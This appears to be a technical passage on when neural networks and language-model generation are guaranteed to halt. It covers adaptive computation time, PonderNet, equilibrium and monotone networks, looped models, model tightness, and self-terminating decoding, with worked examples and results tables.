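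A program could watch for a repeated context window and stop the run at the first one, since the repeat would prove that the run would never end by itself. This is practical for a model stuck on one sentence, but not for one that counts upwards, which could go on for an immense time without a repeat. The proof fails if the generation loop picks tokens at random, because the same window can then continue in different ways.

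A finite window makes the halting question decidable, but there is probably no fast test that works in general. Li and Wang proved that fixed-precision transformers with a window of about s tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s cells of memory, provided s is at least the length of the input. Such a transformer could be built to output the end token if the answer is yes and loop forever if it is no. A fast test for halting would therefore solve all of these problems quickly, including Sokoban puzzles and others for which nobody knows a fast method.

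The argument also depends on what the surrounding program does when a text grows longer than the window. Cui and colleagues compared several methods for a model with a fixed window and fixed precision. The last column of the table follows from the amount of memory.

| What the program does with the text | Memory of the whole system | Halting decidable in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the text with a short summary when the window is full | Fixed | Yes |
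| Removes one token from the front and adds one at the end, at each step | Proportional to the input | Yes |
| Removes one token from the front and adds up to two at the end | Unlimited | No |
| Reads and writes an external memory | Unlimited | No |

Two of these systems could have the same weights but different answers in the last column. Someone who relies on the finite-state argument therefore has to inspect both the model and the program around it. If the program stops when the window is full, the argument is unnecessary, because the window then acts as a step budget.

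### One form, many functions

The small network at the start of this section has 11 adjustable numbers, 8 in its hidden neurons and 3 in its output neuron. A forward pass takes 18 operations whatever their values, so the operation count doesn't show which function the network computes. With one setting, the network computes a ranking function that proves a loop halts. Reversing the signs of the two output weights gives a function that rises whenever the first one falls, so it no longer proves that the loop halts. Setting all 11 numbers to zero makes the network output 0 for every input.

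The same is true of a large transformer before and after training. Its number of layers and its width determine how long a forward pass takes and which functions it can compute, but its weights determine which of those functions it does compute. The theorems about Turing machines have the same limitation, because the weights in their proofs are set by hand. Brösamle and Eckstein stress that the existence of suitable weights does not mean training will find them. They trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic search. Models that summarised their work as they went reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the full text failed once it grew too long. A larger network helped with the long texts, but raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits had a negligible effect.

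The weights also determine whether the generation loop ends. Suppose the last layer adds a constant to the end token's score before the loop picks the token with the highest score. If the constant is large enough, the model stops immediately on every prompt, and if it is negative enough, the model never stops. Both models have the same architecture and take the same number of steps per forward pass.

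## Bounding networks that choose how long to compute

Counting the layers of a network does not bound its number of steps if it repeats a block of layers until some condition holds. Such a network may stop because its structure forces it to, because training happened to make it stop, or because it reaches a cap on the number of repetitions, which is a step budget inside the forward pass. Training alone does not guarantee that the network will stop on untested inputs.

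### Adaptive Computation Time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a recurrent network that can update its hidden state several times per input. After each update, an extra neuron called the halting unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, adds a bias and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The program adds up these values and moves on to the next input once the total reaches 0.99.

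If the halting unit outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1, so the network stops after the third update. Its answer is a weighted average of the outputs from the three updates, with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The last weight is 0.3 instead of 0.4 so that the weights sum to 1.

If training rewarded only accuracy, the network would tend to use as many updates as it could. Graves therefore adds a penalty equal to a constant τ times the sum of the number of updates and the last weight. In the example, the penalty is 3.3τ. He chose τ by hand and found that the results were quite sensitive to it. He notes that finding the smallest number of steps that solves a problem would mean solving the halting problem in general, so the penalty is a practical substitute.

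He tested the method on parity. The input has 64 numbers, each 1, −1 or 0, and the network must determine whether the number of ones is odd. The network was wrong almost 40% of the time without the extra updates, compared with 50% for guessing. The average error was below 5% with the updates and τ at 0.03 or less.

The stopping rule alone does not force the loop to end. The halting unit's output is always above 0, but if its successive outputs were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total would never pass 1/2.

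A bounded state limits how many updates the network can run before it halts. In the parity network, every number in the state lies between −1 and 1. If the halting unit's weights add up to 10, ignoring their signs, and its bias is 1, then its input never falls below −9 and its output never falls below about 0.000123. The sum of its outputs must then reach 0.99 within 8,024 updates. This bound has to be recalculated whenever training changes the weights. It also assumes exact arithmetic. In a common 16-bit format, 0.5 + 0.000123 rounds back to 0.5, so the sum could get stuck there and the loop would never end.

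Training can also reduce a penalty on computing time without making the network stop soon. Graves tried treating the halting unit's output at each update as the probability of stopping there, and penalised the expected number of updates. Suppose the unit outputs 0.98, then 0 for twenty updates, and then 1. The expected number is 0.98 · 1 + 0.02 · 22 = 1.42, but the total probability of stopping reaches 0.99 only at update 22. Graves's networks learned this pattern, and made their last outputs so large that they dominated the average despite their small weight.

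Graves also capped the number of updates, usually at 100, which guarantees that his networks halt. Trained networks used far fewer, so the cap mattered mainly early in training. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applies the same rule to a network with a fixed stack of layers and sets the last halting value to 1, so the total always passes the threshold by the last layer, whatever the weights.

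### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the running total with a random draw. After round n, the network outputs a number λₙ between 0 and 1, and the program stops with that probability. The probability of stopping at exactly round n is therefore

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁) λₙ.

If the halting probability λ is 0.2 in every round, the network runs for 5 rounds on average, and the chance that it is still running after 20 rounds is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%.

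During training, the program averages the error of each round's answer, weighted by the probability of stopping at that round. A second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to penalise differences between the network's stopping distribution and a target in which each round reached has the same chance λₚ of being the last. The target has a mean of 1/λₚ rounds, so λₚ is easier to choose than τ.

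The target influences the average number of rounds but doesn't fix it. On parity, Banino and colleagues set a target mean of 10 rounds, but the network settled at about 3. They also trained networks on inputs with up to 48 non-zero numbers out of 96 and tested them on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right and used about 5 rounds, while Adaptive Computation Time did no better than guessing.

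PonderNet's form does not guarantee that the network will halt with probability 1. If λₙ were 1/(n + 1)², the chances of stopping at successive rounds would start at 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and the network would run forever with probability 1/2. Training makes endless runs unlikely on inputs like the training data, but it does not rule them out on other inputs. A designer could rule them out by keeping λ at or above, say, 0.05. The network would then halt with probability 1, after at most 20 rounds on average, though up to 0.6% of runs could still last more than 100 rounds.

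Banino and colleagues allow evaluation with or without a cap on the number of rounds. With a cap of N, the program stops by round N regardless of the random halting draw. They used a cap of 20 in the parity experiments.

### Networks that iterate until nothing changes

*Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) defines a network's output as a fixed point, a state that one more round of computation would leave unchanged. The simplest way to find a fixed point is to repeat the network's block until the state settles, although faster search methods exist. A deep equilibrium model has no halting unit, but *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes two ways to end the search: after a fixed number of rounds, or once the state changes by less than a set tolerance.

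The tolerance test may never succeed. For example, a network's state could be a single number z that each update replaces with max(wz + x, 0), where x is the input and w is the weight. The table shows what happens when x is 1 and z starts at 0.

| w | Successive states | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 7, … | None |
| −2 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1/3 |

With w = 0.5 the state settles. With w = 2 it grows forever, and with w = −2 it alternates forever, even though a fixed point exists. Training could move w to any of these values.

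### The contraction bound

The state always settles if the update is a contraction, which means that for some fixed number L below 1, applying the update to any two states leaves them at most L times as far apart as before. The smallest such L is the update's Lipschitz constant, which in the example is the absolute value of w.

A contraction has exactly one fixed point. Since the update leaves the fixed point where it is, each round multiplies the state's distance from it by at most L. After k rounds, a state that started at distance d is at most L^k · d away. To get within a tolerance ε, it is enough that

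k ≥ ln(d/ε) / ln(1/L).

With a starting distance of 1 and a tolerance of 10^−6, this gives the following counts:

| Lipschitz constant | Rounds that suffice |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 13,809 |

Calculating the exact starting distance requires knowing the fixed point, but the first round gives an upper bound. If that round moves the state by c, the starting distance is at most c/(1 − L). For example, if the state moves by 0.1 and L = 0.9, the starting distance is at most 1.

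The tolerance test needs similar care, because the state can change only slightly in a round and still be far from the fixed point. With L = 0.99, the remaining distance can be 99 times the distance the state moved in the last round, so someone who needs an error of at most 10^−6 should wait for a change of about 10^−8.

The bound is useful only if someone can show that L is below 1. In a network that multiplies the state by a weight matrix W, adds the input and applies ReLU, L is at most the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Training can push this factor above 1. A designer could prevent this by scaling W down after each training step, but that would exclude many useful weights, including w = −2, where a fixed point exists but the method of finding it fails.

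### Monotone operator networks

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, found a weaker condition that still gives exactly one fixed point. For a single number, it requires w to be at most 1 − m, where m is a positive margin that the designer chooses. This allows any negative weight, however large. In general, it requires that for every list of numbers v,

v · (v − Wv) ≥ m |v|²,

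where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |v|² is v · v.

They meet this condition by never training W directly. Training adjusts two other tables, A and B, and the program computes W from them:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ.

Here I is the table that leaves every list unchanged, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Substituting this formula for W turns v · (v − Wv) into m|v|² + |Av|², because the two terms with B cancel. Since |Av|² cannot be negative, the condition holds for every A and B. When W is a single number w, the formula becomes w = 1 − m − a², which cannot exceed 1 − m. Every W that meets the condition can be written in this form.

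The plain iteration may still fail, as it does for w = −2. A solver can avoid this by moving only part of the way to the new value in each round. If it keeps three quarters of the old state and takes one quarter of the new value, the states for w = −2 become 0, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328, approaching 1/3. This method converges if the steps are small enough for the weights. Winston and Kolter mostly use another method, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for any positive step size and usually needs fewer rounds.

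Monotone networks are the clearest case of a guarantee that comes from a network's form and holds however the network is trained. For any values of A and B, random or trained, the network has exactly one fixed point, and a suitable solver reaches any positive tolerance in finitely many rounds, at least in exact arithmetic.

For the solver that moves part of the way, the standard bound on the number of rounds depends on m and on K, the largest factor by which I − W can stretch a list. At a good step size, each round multiplies the distance by at most √(1 − m²/K²). With m = 1 and K = 10, getting from distance 1 to 10^−6 takes at most 2,750 rounds, and doubling K roughly quadruples this. Winston and Kolter saw K rise during training, and their faster solver needed more rounds as it did. The form alone does not limit K, so a step bound requires either computing K from the finished weights or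 limiting the size of A and B.

Rounding the weights after training, a common way to save memory, can also weaken the guarantee. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) examines this effect. If the change to W has a spectral norm less than the margin m, some margin remains and the fixed point is still unique.

Winston and Kolter tested their networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With about 170,000 weights, the networks classified 72% to 74% of the test pictures correctly. The best comparable network with a guaranteed unique solution, a type based on differential equations, reached 59%. A monotone network with a million weights reached 89%. The guarantee lowered accuracy compared with ordinary networks. Kaiming He and colleagues had reported about 93% in 2015 for an ordinary network with 0.85 million weights. The solver's calculations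 also made each pass two to three times slower than a pass through an ordinary network.

Ordinary equilibrium models of the same shape broke down within the first few rounds of training, even with 300 solver iterations per pass. Models using the special formula for W also broke down because these runs used a different solver, so the guarantee depends on both the formula and the solver. However, *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) notes that ordinary equilibrium models have worked on language and on ImageNet, a much larger picture collection. Winston and Kolter's evidence for monotone networks comes only from small pictures.

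### Looped language models

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models that run a block of transformer layers repeatedly for each token. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) and others call them looped or depth-recurrent models. These models can compute for longer on a hard token without producing more text, but each extra loop requires a full pass through the block (*LoopCoder-v2*).

The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), known as Huginn, stops much as an equilibrium model does. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026), it stops looping on a token once the KL divergence between successive results falls below 0.0005. In published tests it ran for up to 50 loops. It settled faster on some texts than on others, and its result did not depend much on the starting state. Both behaviors are typical of a contraction, but they were only observed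 in a trained model. Nothing in the model's design ensures that the divergence will fall below the threshold, so the cap on loops has to guarantee that it halts.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of models that run at most four loops. After each loop, an exit gate outputs the probability that the model stops there if it has not already stopped, as in PonderNet. The program computes the total probability of having stopped so far and exits when this reaches a threshold q, rather than drawing at random. If the gate outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the totals are 0.1, 0.37 and 0.685, so with q = 0.6 the model exits after the third loop. The fourth loop is assigned all the remaining probability, which brings the total to 1, so the model exits by then for any weights and any q.

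During training, the gate tended to put all its probability on the last loop. That loop then received the most training and improved further, which strengthened the tendency. To counter this, Zhu and colleagues added a term that rewards spreading the probability across loops. In a second stage, they trained only the gate, teaching it to continue when another loop reduced the prediction error by more than 0.005.

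Pagadala found that the published code runs all four loops for every token and then uses the gate to pick which loop's result to keep. The threshold therefore saves no computation, though the step bound would be four loops even if the code stopped early. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) mentions that real early exits are difficult in practice because fast software for running language models is designed for a fixed depth.

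Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. Pagadala trained a small predictor of whether Ouro's answer would still change, and chose its thresholds to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy on familiar tests. On Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations that was not used to choose the thresholds, the predictor stopped Ouro early on most questions and accuracy fell by 3.26 points. The predictor showed no clear advantage over measuring how much the answer probabilities had changed since the previous loop.

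### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described HRM, a small network with 27 million weights for puzzles such as Sudoku. It works in segments, each producing a complete answer that the next can improve. After each segment, a small layer computes one score for halting and one for continuing. In training, the target for the halting score is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the target for the continuing score comes from the scores after the next segment. HRM stops when the halting score is higher than the continuing score or when it reaches a maximum number of segments.

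*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) gives the default cap as 16 segments. Each segment runs one four-layer module four times and another twice, so a puzzle takes at most 16 · 6 · 4 = 384 layer evaluations, plus the input and output layers. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that the original evaluation ignores the halting scores and always runs to the cap, so every puzzle takes all 384. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) uses halting scores in a small language model, also with a cap of 16, and adds 0.35 to the halting score to favour stopping.

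*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* is an independent analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks of coloured-grid puzzles. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from the first benchmark, against about 41% on the public ones. Replacing its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 points. Repetition mattered much more. Allowing two segments instead of one added 13 points, and allowing eight doubled the one-segment score. Models trained with learned halting scored within a few points of those trained with a fixed 16 segments.

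Most of that benefit came from repetition during training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but run for only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Running more segments at test time added comparatively little. A user of this model could therefore lower the cap at test time to save time, and lose less accuracy than you would expect from the training results.

### Running past the trained depth

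A user can also raise the cap above the number of rounds used in training. The network still halts, but it computes with states that training never produced. The effect on accuracy varies by model and task. Wang and colleagues trained HRM with a cap of 8 segments and ran it with 16. Its accuracy rose on Sudoku, but the extra segments made almost no difference on ARC-AGI.

*dLoop* (2026) reports a similar test on a diffusion language model, which can fill in several tokens at once. Training used up to three extra loops. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of maths problems.

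| Extra loops | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.15 | 27.37 |
| 3 | 78.17 | 26.17 |
| 4 (not in training) | 78.09 | 26.47 |
| 5 (not in training) | 78.39 | 26.77 |

Accuracy held up beyond the trained range but never returned to its peak at two extra loops, so the additional computation bought nothing.

*Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) describes a configuration that loses accuracy when it runs for more or fewer loops than it was trained with. When the loop at run time was built differently from the one in training, accuracy collapsed while the size of the state barely changed. A monitor that only checked for states growing out of control would have missed the failure.

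Training at many depths may help. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) draws the number of loops at random for each training step, with target means of 4, 8 or 32, so the block has to work at all of them. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a survey of looped models, lists random stopping during training and direct limits on how the state can change among the methods for keeping deeper runs stable. These methods do not make accuracy at an untested depth predictable. Capping a model trained with 4 loops at 50 guarantees that it halts, but whoever sets the cap should first measure how often its answers are right at 50 loops.

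## Making text generation end

Limiting the computation in each forward pass does not limit how many passes the generation loop makes. Whether the loop ends depends on the probabilities the network computes and the rule the program uses to pick each token. Some networks are certain to stop under one rule but run forever under another.

### An end token that always has a chance

A language model is tight if it gives total probability 1 to finite texts. If the program draws each token at random from a tight model's own probabilities, it halts with probability 1. The easiest way to prove that a model is tight is to find a number c above 0 such that the end token has probability at least c after every possible text.

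At each step, the text then continues with probability at most 1 − c, so it passes t tokens with probability at most (1 − c)^t. This bound shrinks towards 0 as t grows. An endless text would have to pass every t, so its probability is 0.

The same argument shows that the mean length is at most 1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + … = 1/c tokens. If c is 0.01, the mean is at most 100 tokens, and fewer than one text in 20,000 is longer than 1,000 tokens. If c is 10^−9, the proof still holds, but the mean can be a billion tokens. A system that produces 100 tokens a second would take almost four months to generate a text that long.

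### When the end probability shrinks

The end token's probability can also fall as the text gets longer, so that no fixed c works. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for this case, building on earlier work by Clara Meister and colleagues. Let pₜ be the probability that the text ends at step t if it has not ended before, averaged over all the texts that could have been generated by then. The model is tight exactly when pₜ equals 1 at some step or the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite.

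If pₜ is the chance that a text ends at step t, given that it hasn't ended earlier, the chance of passing T steps is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T). Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + p_T)), which goes to 0 if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, there is a step after which the remaining terms add up to less than 1/2. As long as no pₜ equals 1, a text has some chance of getting that far, and one that does has less than an even chance of ever ending.

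Suppose the end probability at step t is 1/(t + 1). The chance of passing T steps is

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

which goes to 0, so the text ends with probability 1. But the mean length is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Tests would not reveal this. If an engineer ran the model many times and cut off every text at a million steps, the average length would be only about 14 steps.

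If the end probability is 1/(t + 1)² instead, as in the PonderNet example, half of all texts never end. The chance that a text runs past T steps is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which never falls below 1/2. Of the texts that run past 100 steps, 99% never end.

Some recurrent networks end their text with probability 1, while others may generate forever. Du and colleagues describe one of the first kind, whose hidden state grows like the logarithm of t, giving an end probability of exactly 1/(t + 1). In another network, which uses ReLU, the state grows by one at each step. The score of the only ordinary token grows with it while the end token's score stays at 0, so the end probability falls from 50% to 27%, 12%, 5% and so on. About 30% of this network's texts never end, even though the end probability is always above 0.

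A model can also be tight even if the end token is impossible at some steps. For example, a model that ends with probability 0.1 at every even step and never at an odd one is tight, because its end probabilities still sum to infinity.

For models with finitely many states, Du and colleagues give a test that a computer can run. Such a model is tight exactly when every state that generation can reach has some route to the end token. One of their examples uses only the letters a and b, starts with a, and looks only at the last letter:

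| Last letter | Next is a | Next is b | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| b | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The text can never end once a b appears, so only texts made entirely of a's are finite, and their total probability is 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3. Changing the second row so that the text ends after a b with probability 10% makes the model tight. Models whose probabilities come from counts of short word sequences in a collection of finite texts always pass this test, because every state in them occurred in a text that ended.

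Chen and colleagues proved that no test can determine, for every recurrent network with ReLU, whether its text generation will end with probability 1. But a single proof can guarantee this for a whole family of networks if their design keeps the probability of ending from shrinking as the text gets longer.

### Why transformers are tight

Du and colleagues proved that every transformer language model with a fixed number of layers is tight, meaning that its generated text ends with probability 1. They showed that, for any setting of the weights, the probability of ending the text at each step is at least some constant c above 0.

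A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so the lists of numbers that enter the first layer all lie in some bounded region. Attention forms weighted averages, and an average of points stays within the range of those points, however many there are. The other operations in a layer are continuous, so they turn one bounded region into another. After the last layer, every token's score lies between two limits that do not depend on the length of the text. Softmax then gives every token a probability above some fixed c > 0.

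A recurrent network applies its layer again for each token, so its numbers can keep growing as the text gets longer. Du and colleagues proved that these networks are also tight if their activation function is bounded, like tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1.

The theorem gives no value for c, so it allows extremely long outputs. Suppose all scores lie between −10 and 10 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If the end token scores −10 and all the others score 10, the end token's probability at each step is about 2 × 10^−14, and the mean length is about 5 × 10^13 tokens. Generating that many would take about 15,000 years at 100 tokens a second. Nothing suggests that a trained model comes near this.

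The proof also relies on softmax never giving a token a probability of exactly 0. Du and colleagues point out that the proof does not apply to models with sparse outputs, which give some tokens probability 0. Rounding can also produce a probability of 0, since a common 16-bit format turns 2 × 10^−14 into 0.

### How a picking rule can lose the end token

A program can generate text without drawing from the model's full distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps only the most probable results.

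All four rules leave out some tokens at each step, and the end token may be among them. For example, in the repaired model with the letters a and b, a always has probability 70%, so greedy decoding picks it every time and never stops, even though the model is tight.

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that all four rules can fail in this way. Their proof constructs a tight recurrent network on which the rules never stop. They call a rule consistent with a tight model if texts picked by that rule also end with probability 1.

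The network's hidden state has two parts. The numbers in the first part start positive, and the network updates them with positive weights, so they stay positive. The second part has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and that number becomes positive when the token appears in the text.

To score an ordinary token, the network multiplies the first part by positive weights and adds that token's own number from the second part, so the score is always positive. For the end token, the weights on the first part are negative, and its own number is 0 because it has not appeared yet. Its score is therefore always negative, and it ranks last at every step.

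The network applies tanh to its state, which keeps the token scores within fixed limits. The probability of the end token therefore never falls below some positive constant c, so the network is tight, meaning that text sampled from its full distribution ends with probability 1. But a decoding rule that excludes only the least probable token will never pick the end token if the end token is the least probable at every step.

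In a simplified example with fixed scores, two ordinary tokens each score 1 and the end token scores −1. Softmax gives the ordinary tokens about 46.8% each and the end token 6.3%. Sampling from the full distribution ends the text after about 16 tokens on average. Top-k sampling with k = 2 never ends it, because it keeps only the two ordinary tokens. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 never ends it either, because those two tokens together have 93.7% of the probability.

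A proof that a model is tight therefore applies only to programs that sample from the full distribution. With greedy decoding, generation remains an unbounded search.

### How often it happened

Welleck and colleagues chose the weights in their proof by hand, so they also tested trained networks. They used sentences from Wikipedia to train two kinds of recurrent network, a plain one with tanh and an LSTM, which has a more elaborate memory. Both kinds are tight. The trained networks then continued sentences from their first ten tokens. The table gives the percentage, averaged over ten training runs, of texts that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sentence.

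| Picking rule | Plain network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greedy | 12.35 | 1.53 |
| Beam search with 2 texts | 1.38 | 0.07 |
| Beam search with 4 texts | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nucleus with threshold 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Nucleus with threshold 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Generation failed to end mainly with greedy decoding, and the problem became rarer as the decoding rules considered more tokens. It was worse in GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. After further training on Wikipedia articles, the 117-million-weight version reached the 500-token limit in 37.9% of greedy continuations.

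A text cut off at a limit might still have ended later. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, repeated the test on recurrent networks with much higher limits, up to about 100,000 tokens. The share of unfinished greedy texts did not fall towards 0, which is good evidence that many of them would never have ended. The examples in both papers mostly show a phrase repeating.

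### Keeping the end token among the candidates

Welleck and colleagues' simplest remedy is to add the end token to the candidates at every step. In top-k sampling, the program draws from the k most probable tokens and the end token. In nucleus sampling, it draws from the end token and the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold.

The program divides the candidates' probabilities by their total to make them add up to 1. Because the total is at most 1, this never lowers the end token's probability. If the model always gives the end token a probability of at least c, the new rule does too, and the bound (1 − c)^t still holds. The change takes a line or two of code and needs no retraining.

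The text can still run for a very long time if c is small. With this change, 0.04% of the plain network's texts still reached 1,500 tokens under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.2. Welleck and colleagues attribute this to the limit being finite. The change also doesn't help greedy decoding, which would still choose a more probable token over the end token at each step.

### A model whose end probability only rises

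To cover greedy decoding, Welleck and colleagues changed the model itself. Their self-terminating model computes the end token's probability separately from the others. At each step i, it computes a number sᵢ between 0 and 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant that the designer chooses. The end probability at step t is

pₜ = 1 − s₁ · s₂ · … · sₜ.

The other tokens share the remaining probability by softmax as usual. Each new factor is below 1, so the product shrinks and the end probability rises at every step. No factor exceeds 1 − ε, so

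pₜ ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^t.

Once the end token's probability pₜ is above 1/2, no other token can be as probable, so greedy decoding must pick the end token. The probability passes 1/2 at the latest when t exceeds −ln 2 / ln(1 − ε), which is about 0.693/ε. With ε = 10^−4, greedy decoding must stop by about step 6,931. Beam search that keeps k texts needs at most k more steps.

These step bounds hold for every prompt and every setting of the weights, so training cannot break them, just as it cannot remove the fixed point of a monotone operator network. The guarantee is weaker for top-k and nucleus sampling. After step 6,931, the end token is always a candidate and has a more than 50% chance of being chosen at each step. The text therefore ends with probability 1, usually within a few more steps, but there is no fixed limit on its length.

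The guarantee holds only if the program computes the formula with enough precision. In a common 16-bit format, 1 − 10^−4 rounds to 1, which breaks the guarantee.

### Letting the end probability fall again

An end probability that can only rise does not suit ordinary language. Choi and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from two sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl". After "boy", the right end probability is 1/2. If a comma follows, it should drop to almost 0, because the sentence continues. A self-terminating model can't lower the probability, so it must be wrong either after "boy" or after the comma.

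Their non-monotonic version keeps the lower bound but lets the probability move freely above it:

pₜ = (1 − sₜ) · (1 − (1 − ε)^t) + sₜ.

Here sₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current text alone. The end probability is close to the lower bound 1 − (1 − ε)^t when sₜ is close to 0, and close to 1 when sₜ is close to 1.

With ε = 10^−4, the lower bound at step 100 is about 1%. If the text has just reached a full stop and sₜ is 0.5, the end probability is 50.5%. If the next token starts a new clause and sₜ drops to 0.001, the end probability falls back to 1.1%. The lower bound is the same as before, so greedy decoding still has to stop by about step 6,931.

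### What the guarantee cost

Both papers used perplexity to measure the effect on quality. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

For the plain recurrent network, Welleck and colleagues report the following results with greedy decoding:

| ε | Must stop by about step | Texts that reached 1,500 tokens | Perplexity |
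|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | – | 12.35% | 186.4 |
| 10^−4 | 6,931 | 0.02% | 188.4 |
| 10^−3 | 693 | 0.00% | 191.6 |
| 10^−2 | 69 | 0.00% | 229.1 |

The zeros in the last two rows follow from the formula, since those models could not have reached 1,500 tokens. With ε = 10^−4, the formula allows outputs that long, but they were rare.

For GPT-2, Welleck and colleagues used ε = 0.0025, which forces the text to end by about step 277. The share of texts that reached 500 tokens fell from 37.9% to 0, but perplexity rose 30%, from 20.92 to 27.25. They had also tried ε = 0.001, which forces an end only by step 693, and some texts ran past 500 tokens.

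Choi and colleagues tested both designs on a slightly different copy of GPT-2, with greedy decoding and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 20.72, and 27% of its texts exceeded the limit.

| ε | Must stop by about step | Non-monotonic: texts past 1,000 tokens | Non-monotonic: perplexity | Self-terminating: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^−4 | 1,386 | 7% | 21.63 | 21.80 |
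| 10^−4 | 6,931 | 22% | 20.86 | 21.21 |
| 5 × 10^−5 | 13,863 | 24% | 20.76 | 21.19 |
| 10^−5 | 69,314 | 23% | 20.69 | 21.16 |

The non-monotonic model predicted text better than the self-terminating one at every ε, and with ε = 10^−5, the setting Choi and colleagues recommend, it matched the ordinary model. But GPT-2 can handle only 1,024 tokens, and every bound in the table is higher than that, so the model would reach its limit before the guarantee took effect. At the recommended setting, 23% of texts still passed 1,000 tokens, and the difference from the ordinary model's 27% is smaller than the variation between training runs. So the experiment does not show that a transformer can have a useful bound without worse perplexity. Welleck and colleagues' model did have a useful bound, but its perplexity was worse.

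The self-terminating model did worse than the ordinary one in some of these tests. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.2 and ε = 10^−5, 73% of its texts exceeded 1,000 tokens, compared with 25% for the ordinary model and 21% for the non-monotonic one. Choi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the rule that the end probability may only rise. Under that rule, a model has to keep the probability low at every early full stop, because it can't lower the probability again to continue the text.

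With top-k sampling at k = 2 or 4, all three models finished every text. Changing how the next token is chosen therefore solved the problem in practice for GPT-2, but it doesn't guarantee that generation will end.

### Long texts

The lower bound causes more trouble when a program draws tokens at random from the full distribution. The chance of continuing at step t is at most (1 − ε)^t, so the chance of passing T steps is at most

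(1 − ε)^(1 + 2 + … + T) = (1 − ε)^(T(T + 1)/2).

With ε = 10^−4, this falls below 1/2 at T = 118, so at least half of all texts must end within 118 tokens, although greedy decoding could run for almost 7,000. This limit follows from the formula for both designs, whatever the network has learned.

| ε | Greedy decoding must stop by about step | At least half of random texts end within |
|---|---|---|
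| 10^−3 | 693 | 37 tokens |
| 10^−4 | 6,931 | 118 tokens |
| 10^−5 | 69,314 | 372 tokens |

These lengths are enough for single sentences but too short for long answers. For half of the random texts to be able to pass 100,000 tokens, ε can be at most about 1.4 × 10^−10, which makes the bound for greedy decoding about five billion tokens. A designer could replace 1 − (1 − ε)^t with a lower bound that stays at 0 for the first 100,000 steps and then rises quickly. The proof would still work, because it only requires the lower bound to pass 1/2 eventually, but the model would behave much like an ordinary one with a token limit.

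A token limit also lets the program report that a text is incomplete. It cannot do this when the lower bound forces an end token, because the same token follows a finished answer. The formula does not depend on whether the sentence is complete, so a text can break off in the middle and still count as finished.

### Current models

There seems to be no documented case of a current language model using either design. Developers train models to make the end token probable where the text should end, and use token limits to stop generation when that fails.

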